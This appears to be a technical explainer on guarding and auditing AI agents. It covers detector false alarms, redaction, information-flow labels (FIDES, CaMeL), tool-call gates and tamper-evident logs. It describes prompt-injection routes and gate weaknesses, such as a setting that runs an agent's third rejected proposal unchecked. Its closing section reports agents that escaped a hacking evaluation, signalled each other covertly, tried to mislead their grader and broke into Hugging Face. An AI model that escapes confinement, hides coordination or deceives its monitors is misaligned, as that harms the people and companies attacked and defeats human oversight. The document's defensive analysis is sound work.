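An agent makes many calls, so even a low false-alarm rate per call can interrupt many harmless tasks. If the rate is 0.5% and each check is independent of the others, the chance of no false alarm in a harmless 40-call task is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. The detector therefore interrupts about 18% of such tasks. For ticket 4182, with four calls, the chance of an interruption is 2%. To keep interruptions of 40-call tasks below 1%, the shop would need a rate of about 0.025%, or one false alarm in 4,000 calls.

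Most of the alarms would also be false, because attacks are rare. If one call in 10,000 contains an attack and the detector catches 95% of attacks, then 10,000 calls produce on average:

- 0.95 real alarms (1 × 0.95)
- 50 false alarms (9,999 × 0.005)

Only 0.95 of about 51 alarms, or 2%, are real. An employee who reviews them would reject about 50 false alarms for every real one, and might well start approving them without reading them. Even if the detector caught every attack, the share of alarms that are real would still be 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise that share to 16%.

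The 18% figure is correct only if the checks are independent, and for most agents they aren't. The framework resends the ticket's text at every later call, and a classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so a ticket that passes at the second call will also pass at the third and fourth. If all 40 calls contained only the same text, the detector would interrupt 0.5% of tasks rather than 18%. The rate for real tasks is somewhere in between, because each call also adds new text. A detector that scores the whole context at once may also change its result when the surrounding text changes, and a judge may answer differently the second time.

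Repeating a check doesn't improve detection much, because a classifier that misses an injection when a ticket arrives will usually miss it again.

Checking the whole conversation repeatedly also prolongs a single false alarm, because the flagged sentence stays in the stored history after a refusal. When used with Amazon Bedrock's guardrails, Strands Agents overwrites the user's flagged message in the history so that it doesn't block follow-up questions.

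False alarms also cluster by type of task. A classifier that flags password confirmations will interrupt every password change and perhaps nothing else, so the average false alarm rate is a poor predictor of any particular user's experience.

The shop can measure its own false-positive rate before it blocks anything. Strands Agents describes a shadow mode, in which a hook records what the guardrail would have blocked and lets the agent continue. If the detector flags none of 600 separate harmless tool results, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. It couldn't conclude this from 600 calls that repeat the same few tickets.

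### Checking everything again, or only what is new

A hook that checks the whole context before every call scans the early text many times. If each of 40 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the hook scans 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the next and 80,000 at the last:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,000 × 820 = 1,640,000 tokens

Checking only the new material scans 80,000 tokens, about one-twentieth as many as checking the full context each time. If the larger version of PromptGuard 2 processed one segment at a time at the speed Meta measured, the full checks would take about five minutes in total and the checks of new material about 15 seconds. These figures leave out the system prompt and tool descriptions, which came to 12,800 tokens in Claude Code. Checking them at all 40 steps would add 512,000 tokens.

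Caching can help only if the hook divides the context into pieces. NeMo can store a guardrail model's response and reuse it when the same input comes back. NVIDIA recommends this feature in its *Release Notes* for cases where identical inputs are common. A working agent's full context changes at every call, so a cache of full contexts would almost never find a match. If the hook checks each message separately, the cache can supply the result for every message it has already checked.

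Cloudera, a data-platform company, gets a similar saving from the order of its checks. Its *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* runs pattern checks first, then masks personal data and runs any custom checks, and runs the judges last. One judge checks only new tool results, and another checks each new user message once.

Checking only new material has several blind spots:

- Two harmless messages can be a problem together. One may contain a customer's name and another a medical detail, and only a check that reads both would find that the context now links them.
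- Old material can change. A hook that looks only at the end of the message list would miss a new summary or an edited tool description.
- A missing instruction, such as a dropped "no refund on this one", gives the detector nothing to scan.
- The detector may have improved since the first check, for instance because the shop added a pattern that morning.

A hook can avoid some of these gaps with little extra processing. It can store a fingerprint of every message and tool description, and check any whose fingerprint has changed. It can also include the end of the previous piece in each check, to catch text that crosses a boundary. According to its documentation, Sheltron does something similar for long inputs, reading them in windows of 1,024 tokens that overlap by 256. The shop could also run a full check only before steps it can't undo, such as a refund. These measures would not reliably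 connect a name at the second step with a medical detail at the thirtieth, unless a full check happened to follow.

### Removing text instead of refusing the call

A rewriting hook can remove the text that the detector flagged (redaction) instead of refusing the call. The model then answers without that text, so its answer may change.

Grafana replaces every match with the same text, `[REDACTED]`. Suppose the customer on ticket 4182 has closed one bank account and opened another, and asks which of them received the refund. Both account numbers would appear to the model as [REDACTED], so it couldn't answer. Numbered placeholders such as [ACCOUNT_1] and [ACCOUNT_2] keep the accounts distinct without revealing the numbers. Cloudera's sequence can also restore masked values after the model responds, so the customer can get the real number even though the model never received it. An agent's tool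 calls need the same restoration, because a refund tool needs the real account number to send the money.

A hook can't remove an injection as precisely as it can remove a number. A pattern gives the position of a match, but a classifier like PromptGuard 2 gives one score for a whole segment and doesn't identify the sentence containing the injection. The hook then has to drop the segment or the entire ticket. If the dropped segment also contained "the parcel came this morning, so I don't need the refund after all", the agent might pay a refund the customer no longer wants.

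False alarms are harder to notice when a hook rewrites context than when a gate refuses a call. A mistaken refusal stops the run, so someone can investigate. If a rewriting hook removes harmless text by mistake, the agent carries on and may give a wrong answer that looks normal. The hook can leave a notice in place of the text, such as "A security check removed part of this ticket", so that the model can pass the ticket to an employee, though the model may still ignore the notice and guess.

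The order of the checks matters too. Grafana redacts text before a judge reads it, so the company that runs the judge doesn't receive the redacted number either. NVIDIA advises against running input rails in parallel if they change the text.

Some agents can't redact a prompt before the model receives it. Grafana lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as examples. For these agents, Grafana can remove the number from its own stored copy of the conversation, but the model provider will already have received the number.

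## Rules that join what the agent has read to what it is about to do

Suppose an investment firm gives its staff an agent that can read deal files, search the web and send email. Ana is advising on a takeover, so the agent may open the deal file for her. It may also email people outside the firm, which her work requires every day. But the firm forbids sending anything from the file to outsiders until the deal is public.

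Each step may be harmless on its own, as with a database read followed by an external email. A gate that stopped the agent once it had opened the file would make the agent useless for Ana's work. A gate that read only the email would have too little information. It could search for the target company's name, but the model might write "the Rotterdam business will probably accept 14 a share". That sentence could be a leak or a remark from yesterday's newspaper, depending on whether the agent has opened the file.

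The gate must therefore keep a record of what the agent has read. Schneider's rule against sending after reading requires only one bit of memory, but it would also block every harmless email once the agent had read anything. Recent systems store more, mainly so that they can block fewer harmless actions.

### A policy that takes the whole path into account

Kaptein and colleagues give such rules a general form. A policy is a function π(A, P, s, Σ) that returns a number between 0 and 1, and its four inputs are:

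- **A, the agent's identity.** This includes what the organisation has registered about the agent, such as its purpose, owner, risk class and tools. It also includes a fingerprint of the agent's definition, which reveals later changes.
- **P, the path so far.** This is the list of completed steps, with the type, input and output of each. A step can be a model call, a tool call or a task handed to another agent.
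- **s, the proposed action.** The policy receives its type and its input, since the output doesn't exist yet.
- **Σ, the organisation's state.** This holds facts about all the agents together, such as which of them have read which category of data.

The number is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The function is deterministic, so an auditor with the same four inputs can recompute the decision.

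Σ matters when no single agent's path contains the violation. Suppose the firm maintains a barrier between its advisers and its traders. An agent on the advisory side reads about a pending deal, then asks an agent on the trading side for help. Each agent has stayed within its own permissions. The policy can catch the violation only because Σ records which side of the barrier the first agent has read from.

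One of their sample policies would be enough for Ana's email. It assigns each data source a sensitivity level. When an agent proposes to send something outside, the policy scores the action by dividing the highest level the agent has read so far by the top of the scale. If the deal file is 9 on a scale of 10, the email scores 0.9. The firm chooses the scores at which an action goes ahead, waits for a person to review it, or is blocked.

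When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which they describe as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. This is correct only if the violations are independent. Two policies that respond to the same deal file would count it twice. An action could also be blocked even though every policy gives it a low score, because twenty scores of 0.05 combine to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

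The sample policy for approvals has a gap too. It counts an external action by a high-risk agent as a violation if the path contains no human approval. Read literally, the policy would let one approval early in the task cover every later email, so a firm would want to tie each approval to a particular message.

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent asks the policy engine for a decision but could skip the request, from enforced compliance, where the engine sits between the agent and its tools and every action must pass through it. Only enforced compliance supports a guarantee. Their example is a product from Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work, and they write that agents "call the engine before each step". That counts as enforced only if an agent's action is blocked when it doesn't call the engine.

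The paper reports no experiments. Kyvvu's engine still treats its scores as severity ratings rather than the intended probabilities, because nobody has enough labelled records of real violations to calibrate them. A score of 0.9 for Ana's email means "very sensitive", not that nine in ten such emails would break the rule.

### Labels that travel with the text

The sensitivity score records only the most sensitive thing the agent has read. A provenance label is more specific, because it tags a piece of context with where the text came from or who may see it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses two labels. An integrity label marks text as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

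Labels spread from inputs to outputs by fixed rules. Anything made from both trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dana may read another, only Ben and Cem may read text made from both. A language model's response gets the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced it.

Suppose only Ana and Ben may read the deal file, and Ana's request starts the run with a trusted context that anyone may read.

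| Step | What happens | Is the context trusted? | Who may read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the restricted deal file | Yes | Ana and Ben |
| 2 | It reads a public web page about the target | No | Ana and Ben |
| 3 | It drafts a summary | No | Ana and Ben |
| 4 | It proposes to email the summary to Carol, an outside investor | No | Ana and Ben |
| 5 | The gate compares the labels with its rules and refuses | No | Ana and Ben |

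Anyone may read the web page, so it doesn't change the list of readers. But a stranger could have written it, so everything the model produces afterwards is untrusted, including the decision to send an email.

The gate at step 5 can apply two rules from Costa and colleagues. The first permits an action with real consequences only if the agent chose it in a trusted context, and the second permits a message only if every recipient may read its contents. Ana's email fails both. Neither rule depends on recognising the deal in the summary's wording, so paraphrasing the deal doesn't get the email past the gate.

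*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, lets a tool send data if either rule holds. The reasoning is that an agent that has read nothing hostile is presumably doing what its user wants. Without step 2, the context would still be trusted, so the email to Carol would go out with the deal in it. Accepting either rule protects against prompt injection but not against a mistake by Ana or the model, so a firm that means "never" has to require both.

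### How CaMeL and FIDES keep the context clean

If the agent puts every web page and email into its context, the context soon becomes untrusted and the gate blocks most actions. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text when the program needs it. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and these records, and allows or denies the call. An injected sentence can change a variable's value but can't add a step to the program.

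FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes. On ticket 4182, it could work like this:

1. The agent reads the ticket. The text is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks an isolated model whether the ticket requests a refund, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model reads the answer and asks the isolated model to draft a reply, which goes into another variable.
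4. The planning model proposes an email with that variable as its text and the address from the shop's account record as its recipient.
5. The gate checks that the choice of action and the recipient are trusted, and the framework then inserts the text and sends the email.

The request for ten customers' addresses reaches the isolated model but not the planning model. The isolated model has no tools and no other customers' records. Its yes-or-no answer still comes from untrusted text, so FIDES labels the answer as carrying only one bit, and a policy can accept an untrusted answer that small.

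Even a one-bit answer can do harm, though, because an attacker who controls the ticket can control the answer. That's fine if the question is whether the customer asks for a refund, since the customer is entitled to ask, but if the question is whether the customer is owed a refund, the customer can approve their own.

FIDES also assumes that the user, the planning model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. An outside MCP service that hides an instruction in its tool description violates that assumption. The labels follow only direct flows of data, so someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may learn something about the secret data that led to those calls, much as a customer might infer a fraud investigation from the kind of reply the shop sends.

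### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, pairing each of the benchmark's 97 user tasks with every attack goal in the same environment and averaging five runs. Against an ordinary agent without checks, 152 attacks succeeded. With label checks on, none succeeded after they excluded cases that AgentDojo scored wrongly and actions that their policies allowed.

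The zero partly reflects how the fields were labeled. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every place an attack could appear in the test. The shop would have to guess which fields attackers might use. If it marked product names as trusted and an attacker put an instruction in one, the gate would let the resulting action through.

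The share of harmless tasks completed, in per cent, tells more:

| Environment | No checks | Label checks, nothing hidden | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (messaging) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

According to the paper, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks, but 34 percentage points fewer than the agent with no checks. A better model narrows the gap with the unchecked agent, since GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16%.

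But a better model can't recover all of the loss. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it. The gate can't distinguish this from a prompt injection, because in both cases untrusted text determines a payment. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads along the way, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

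Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance differ widely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss on AgentDojo comparatively modest, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes performance as comparable and says CaMeL eliminates nearly all attacks. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results, with CaMeL completing 18% to 31% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, compared with 65% to 88% without a defence. CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a newer set in which the agent has to follow some instructions from third parties.

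Zhang and colleagues tested their own adaptation of CaMeL as a comparison for a rival system, so their AgentDojo figures probably understate how well the original performs. CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn is easier to believe, because its planning model writes the program before any tool has run, so the program can't base its next step on an email opened later.

### When harmless emails stop too

Suppose Ana continues the same conversation after step 5 and asks the agent to tell Carol that lunch is at one. The deal file is still in the context, so the label still allows only Ana and Ben to read what the model writes. The gate blocks the lunch email for the same reason it blocked the summary.

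Within a conversation, labels only get stricter, because each new document can remove readers from the list but never add any. After a dozen files from different teams, the list may be empty, and the agent then can't email anyone. Compacting the conversation doesn't help, because a summary of the deal file inherits the file's label. If the agent saves a note for later, the note needs the label too, or the agent could read the deal's details the next day as unrestricted text.

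Ana could start a new conversation for the lunch email. This works because the new context is empty, and it takes little effort. It works less well for an agent that runs unattended for hours.

**Isolation** delays the build-up because the planning model doesn't read a deal file that stays in a variable, so it can still write to Carol about lunch. This stops working once the planning model has to know what the file says. Costa and colleagues also mention a more permissive method by other researchers, which estimates which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone. The new response then needs only the labels of those messages, which for the lunch email would not include the deal file.

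**Approved release** deliberately changes the label. Ben might write a public statement from the deal file, and the firm's lawyer could mark the statement as readable by anyone. The agent can then send it, while the gate still applies its rule to the rest of the file. Kolluri and colleagues do not let their agent ask for this kind of release, because whether private information may be sent depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to ask a person about each message.

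They do let the agent ask a person to endorse untrusted text, which changes its label to trusted. Suppose a colleague emails Ana a list of ten jobs for the agent. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, a person has to approve each of the ten actions that follow. If Ana endorses the email first, she answers one question and the agent does all ten jobs. But that one answer carries more risk, because an eleventh job hidden in the email would become trusted too.

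Human approval of individual actions is the most common last resort. Kaptein and colleagues object that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval step through a series of innocent-looking actions. By the time a person is asked to approve an action, the agent's actions so far may already contain a violation.

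Kolluri and colleagues argue that it is fairer to compare guarded and unguarded agents by how often each would have to interrupt someone. Earlier tests compared a guarded agent that gets no human help with an unguarded one that never has to ask, which made labels seem to hurt performance a lot. Real products routinely ask for approval. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, reads without permission but asks before other tool calls.

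By that measure, basic label checks cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without losing any tasks. The paper's new agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans, for instance by leaving a variable unopened until it has finished everything else. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks with no approvals at all.

This argument is convincing for a coding assistant whose user is at the keyboard. It is weaker for a support desk at night, when a refused action has to wait. The tests also measured how often an agent would have interrupted people for approval in runs without attacks. Because every request was treated as approved, the results don't show how well people would decide.

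### What a gate at the tool call can see

Several products and prototypes place a gate directly before the tool call without tracking labels through the agent. They differ mainly in how much of the agent's history the gate receives.

#### Only the call

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification for "pre-action authorization." Each agent has a signed document that lists its permitted capabilities and limits, such as $5,000 per payment. Before every tool call, a hook compares the call's parameters with those limits and allows or denies it. The call is also blocked if the check can't be completed. The hook doesn't use a language model, and its median decision time was 53 ms, excluding network time.

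Uchibeke tested the hook with a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. Under a strict policy, none of 879 did, and nobody won the $5,000 prize. But the strict policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so no transfer, legitimate or not, could have succeeded. The contest shows that the hook can block transfers even when the model has been fooled, but it doesn't measure how many useful tasks the agent could still complete under a policy practical for a real bank. Uchibeke, who founded the company that runs the contest, says that participants chose their own level and that the comparison wasn't randomised.

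The gate judges each call separately, so, as Uchibeke acknowledges, a series of small permitted transfers could add up to a forbidden one. A draft of the next version keeps running totals. At Ana's firm, the gate could refuse all email to Carol or allow all of it, but it lacks the information to distinguish the deal summary from the lunch email.

#### A fixed set of facts about the path

Before each tool call, ActGov summarizes the path for its gate in a fixed form, as a set of records with a limited choice of values. Software computes some values directly, such as whether the call sends data outside or whether a required approval is still missing. A language model picks others, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted source. Fixed rules then decide using only these records.

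A language model also drafts the rules before deployment, and a program called a solver searches for any combination of records that would make the rules break a stated security requirement. If it finds none, the rules meet that requirement for every possible set of records. The proof doesn't cover whether the records are accurate. If the model records that Carol's address came from Ana when it came from the web page, the rules will allow an email that should have been blocked, even though the rules themselves are correct.

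Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 3–7% to zero, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. On AgentDyn, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded with ActGov, and the drop in that share ranged from zero with Qwen3.6-flash to 17 points with DeepSeek-v4-pro.

These results are much better than those of the paper's other defences on AgentDyn, but the rules had been prepared for the same kind of task. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of harmless tasks, down from 60%. With the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, it completed 22%. A shop that added a new tool would probably see many refusals until someone updated the rules. The AgentDyn test may also have been easier than it seems. It has only 60 user tasks, and the researchers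 divided pairs of tasks and attacks between preparation and testing, so the same user tasks probably appeared in both.

#### The conversation itself

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, use a language model to decide whether an agent's tool call may proceed. According to Google Cloud, a gateway intercepts any response from the agent's model that contains a tool call. A judging model receives the user's prompt, the conversation history, the list of tools, the proposed call and the customer's rules, written in ordinary English. It checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and complies with the rules. If either check fails, the gateway replaces the tool call with a denial, so the agent never receives the call.

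*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Google example similar to Ana's firm, in which a finance agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to addresses inside the company. The gate allows an email to the controller but blocks one to an outside investor. When a planning document contains a hidden instruction to delete draft forecasts, the gate blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

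This gate has the best chance of allowing the lunch email while refusing the summary, because it can read both. But Google warns that the gate's verdicts may vary, as with any judge, and neither Google's overview nor Pogorelec's report gives an error rate. Google recommends a dry run first, much like the shadow mode in Strands Agents.

The judge also has access only to information in the conversation. Google advises customers to put facts such as the date of an earnings release into the agent's instructions. If Ana's framework had compacted the conversation into a summary that left out the file's restricted status, the judge probably wouldn't have that information either, whereas a label stored outside the conversation would survive. The gate also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, so a developer who turned on streaming to make the agent feel faster would lose the check.

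| Gate | What it decides from | Deal summary to Carol | Lunch email to Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaptein and colleagues' sensitivity policy | The highest sensitivity read so far | Scores 0.9 | Scores 0.9 |
| Label checks | Labels on the context and arguments | Refused if the firm requires both rules | Refused while the file is in the context |
| Open Agent Passport | The call and the agent's limits | Depends on whether Carol is on the list | The same answer |
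| ActGov | Fixed records about the task, path and call | Depends on which records the designers chose | Depends on the same records |
| Google's judge | The conversation, tools, rules and proposed call | Probably refused | Probably allowed |

*Decision Gate for LLM Agents* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that combines exact checks with a judging model. Code checks anything that tool records can establish, such as dates and amounts. The model answers narrow questions about the conversation, such as whether the user confirmed a booking. With JevAct, the share of simulated telephone support tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Results for airline bookings were mixed.

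JevAct is meant to reduce agents' mistakes, and one of its settings would be dangerous in a security gate. When the gate objects to a change such as a booking, the agent may revise its proposal. After two objections, the framework carries out the next proposal unchecked, so that the gate can't block the agent forever. If Ana's firm used this setting, an agent that kept proposing the email to Carol would send it on the third attempt.

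## Recording what the model was shown

Suppose the agent promised the customer on ticket 4182 a refund of €90, and three months later a manager asks why, since the limit is €50. The reply is still in the mail system, but the context behind it may be gone, because the framework assembled it for a single call and kept only the conversation. To explain the promise, the shop needs a record of the context made at the time of the call, after the last component had added its text.

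### What the record needs

The main item to record is the context, word for word and in the order the framework sent it. A recorder can save the whole context at every call, or save each message once and give each call a list of references to the saved messages. The second method takes far less space because an agent resends most of its context at every call.

A context rebuilt from references can differ from the original, though. Someone may have edited a help page, or a newer version of the framework may join the parts differently. The recorder should therefore save the page's text rather than its address, along with a hash of the complete request. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the hash. If the rebuilt request has the same hash as the original, the two are almost certainly identical.

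The record also needs the model and its settings. The model name in a request can be an alias, and the version it refers to can change over time. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of field names from an open-source project for monitoring software, has separate fields for the model requested (such as "gpt-4") and the model that answered (such as "gpt-4-0613"). The record should include tool descriptions too, since they can change during a conversation.

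The record needs to include the origin of each part of the context. A message's role isn't enough, because the memory component may add last year's refund policy under the role "user". If the framework replaced older messages with a summary, the record needs both the summary and references to the messages it replaced. Otherwise nobody could tell whether an instruction such as "no refund on this one" was ever in the conversation.

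Material that the framework left out can matter as much as what it sent. Version 0.1.0 of SeeCtx, a Python package released in May 2026, can record these omissions. Its sample record lists a retrieved passage of 3,500 tokens that didn't fit into the budget, with the reason it was left out. A recorder around the model client or in a proxy receives only the finished request, so the code that assembles the context has to report the omissions. SeeCtx includes an assembler that reports them.

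Finally, the record needs each hook's decision and the version of the policy behind it. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for gateways on the Kubernetes server platform, uses one field for the action (allow or deny) and another for whether the check succeeded. With both fields, a reader can distinguish a check that passed the text from one that crashed and let the call continue. The proposal's sample traces name the set of rules but give no version. One trace also records the action "allow" for the rule that denies everything by default, which contradicts the proposal's text and would mislead an investigator who trusted that field.

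Here is an invented record for the third call on ticket 4182, in which the model wrote its reply. The hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "run": "ticket-4182", "call": 3, "sent": "2026-11-12T10:32:07Z",
  "model": {"requested": "example-large",
            "answered": "example-large-0917", "temperature": 0.2},
  "tools": "b81f...",
  "context": [
    {"origin": "shop instructions v12", "role": "system", "text": "a90e..."},
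    {"origin": "employee", "role": "user", "text": "17c4..."},
    {"origin": "model, call 1", "role": "assistant", "text": "5d02..."},
    {"origin": "ticket system", "role": "tool", "text": "e6b3..."},
    {"origin": "model, call 2", "role": "assistant", "text": "09fa..."},
    {"origin": "account database", "role": "tool", "text": "c377..."},
    {"origin": "memory: refund policy 2025", "role": "user", "text": "41d8..."}
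  ],
  "left_out": [
    {"origin": "help page: refunds", "reason": "over budget", "text": "f20c..."}
  ],
  "checks": [
    {"rule": "mask-account", "policy": "v31",
     "action": "rewrite", "outcome": "success"},
    {"rule": "injection", "policy": "v31",
     "action": "allow", "outcome": "failure"}
  ],
  "request_hash": "6ae5...",
  "previous_record": "d413..."
}
```

Each value under `text` is the hash of a message, and the shop stores the message elsewhere under that hash. The last part of the context is the likely cause of the problem, because it is last year's policy, which allowed refunds of up to €100. The current help page didn't fit in the context. The injection check also failed to run, and the call went ahead without it, so the investigator should also check the ticket for an injection.

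None of this proves that the old policy caused the promise. The shop could test that by sending the saved context to the same model 20 times with the policy and 20 times without it, since a single rerun may differ by chance. The test works only while the provider still offers that version of the model.

### What standard tools save by default

Many teams would look for such a record in their monitoring system, where OpenTelemetry is the common standard. Its conventions for generative AI define fields for input messages, system instructions, tool definitions, the model and its settings. A team that fills in all of these fields has most of what it needs to reconstruct a model call.

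By default, however, the text is missing. An earlier version of the rules, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events*, said that tools should not capture user input or model output unless someone turns this on. TrueFoundry, a vendor that reviewed the conventions in August 2026, found that the current event for recording a call's inputs and outputs is also opt-in, and that some programming languages don't support it yet. In the Python package that records calls to OpenAI's models, developers also have to enable the capture of prompts, according to the database company Greptime (2026). With the default settings, the shop's manager would see that call 3 took place, how long it took and how many tokens it used, but not the text of the refund policy.

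Even with capture turned on, the copy may be incomplete. OpenTelemetry requires recording tools to list messages in the order sent but lets them offer ways to filter or shorten the messages. It advises against recording the optional properties of tool definitions by default because they can be long, so a hostile tool description would probably be missing from many traces. OpenTelemetry also has no field for material left out of the context or for the origin of each message. It had none for a check's decision either, so Kube Agentic Networking proposed some.

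The conventions are still changing. TrueFoundry reported in August that they had the status "Development" and no official release. They now have their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice on the old page, says nobody maintains that copy. An older edition, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, told existing tools to keep emitting the version they already used unless a developer opted into the newer one. Two agents in the same company may therefore record the same thing under different names. A search for `gen_ai.prompt`, a field the project has removed, could return nothing even though the prompts are in the log.

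### Full text, redacted text or hashes

Capture is off by default because the text is sensitive, so a team that turns it on has to choose how much to keep. SeeCtx can store everything, replace the content with hashes, keep only the first 100 characters, or drop the content and keep the structure. Each stored record includes the setting used, so a reader can tell whether a short message was originally short or had been truncated.

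| What the shop keeps | Can an investigator read the old refund policy? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Yes | A leak exposes everything the agent read |
| Redacted text | Yes, unless the redaction removed it | The detector misses some secrets and removes some evidence |
| Hashes only | Only if a copy survives elsewhere | The text may be lost for good |

A hash can prove that a preserved text is unchanged, but it can't recover a lost one. Suppose the shop kept only the hash of the refund policy, and the memory component has since overwritten the document. Hashing the current document shows that the model received a different text, but not what that text was. If the shop archived every past version, it can hash each one until it finds the match. Keeping only the hash therefore works well for standing instructions and policies, which companies usually archive, and badly for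 tickets and search results that exist nowhere else.

A hash can also expose the original text. Nobody can reverse the calculation, but anyone can hash a guess and compare the results. An eight-digit customer number has only 100 million possible values, which an ordinary computer can try within minutes. A recorder can prevent this by adding a long random value to each text before hashing it. It stores that value with the text, so someone who has only the hash can't test guesses.

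Redaction is a reasonable compromise for the refund question, which doesn't depend on anyone's account number. It fails if the complaint is that the money went to the wrong account, unless the log uses numbered placeholders to keep the accounts distinct. Keeping only the first 100 characters seems the worst choice for a ticket, because it often keeps the customer's name and can miss an injection later in the text.

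The shop could keep full texts for a few weeks and the records with their hashes for much longer. After the texts expire, an investigator would still know which sources the model received and which checks ran.

### Chained hashes and outside storage

A log is weak evidence if the people or programs under investigation can edit it. In the sample record, `previous_record` holds the hash of the record for call 2, which in turn holds the hash of the record for call 1. Writing rₙ for the content of record n and H for the hash function, each record has the hash

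hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone later deletes the refund policy from the record for call 3, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored with call 4. If they update the record for call 4 to match, its own hash no longer matches the one stored with call 5, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone with full access to the log could recalculate every hash after the edit within seconds. The shop therefore has to copy the latest hash to a place where that person can't change it, such as an account at another company that accepts new entries but no edits. If the shop does this every hour, it can detect a change to any record written before the last copy, but not to records written since then. The copy contains no customer data, so storing it elsewhere adds little privacy risk.

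The chain doesn't prove that the log is complete, because it stays unbroken if the recorder never ran for a model call. Numbering the calls doesn't help when the recorder assigns the numbers. The shop needs a count from another source, such as the provider's bill. If the provider charged for four calls on ticket 4182 and the log has three, one is missing. The shop can check emails against the mail server's log in the same way.

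The chain also does not prove that a record was accurate when the recorder wrote it. If the recorder runs before the memory component adds the refund policy, it will save the wrong context, and the chain will protect that wrong record. Digital signatures have the same limit. They show that someone with the secret key approved the record, so if the agent's own process holds the key, a compromised agent can sign any record.

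The chain covers only the records, which contain hashes of the messages rather than the messages themselves. The shop can therefore delete text from its store, such as a customer's account record, and the chain will still verify.

### The records after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports in August described what investigators could establish. The incident is a good test of agent records because the agents expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and were trying to mislead it.

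OpenAI's technical report dates many events to the minute. The earliest message OpenAI found from one agent to others was on an internal server for software packages, from 17:06 UTC on 12 May, two months before the break-in. The timeline cites the package server's response codes and requests logged by a web proxy. OpenAI also preserved the server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July.

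OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in by combining its records with those of others. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, and that its investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's server. Even if an agent could have edited every record at OpenAI, it would still have left traces at Hugging Face.

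Staff did not always act on the records they had. An alert on 27 June led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI writes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. From these records, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task, which a log of actions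 alone could not have established.

The records had several gaps:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
- When the agents' computing environments reset, recent activity disappeared from many transcripts. Some transcripts also ended early.
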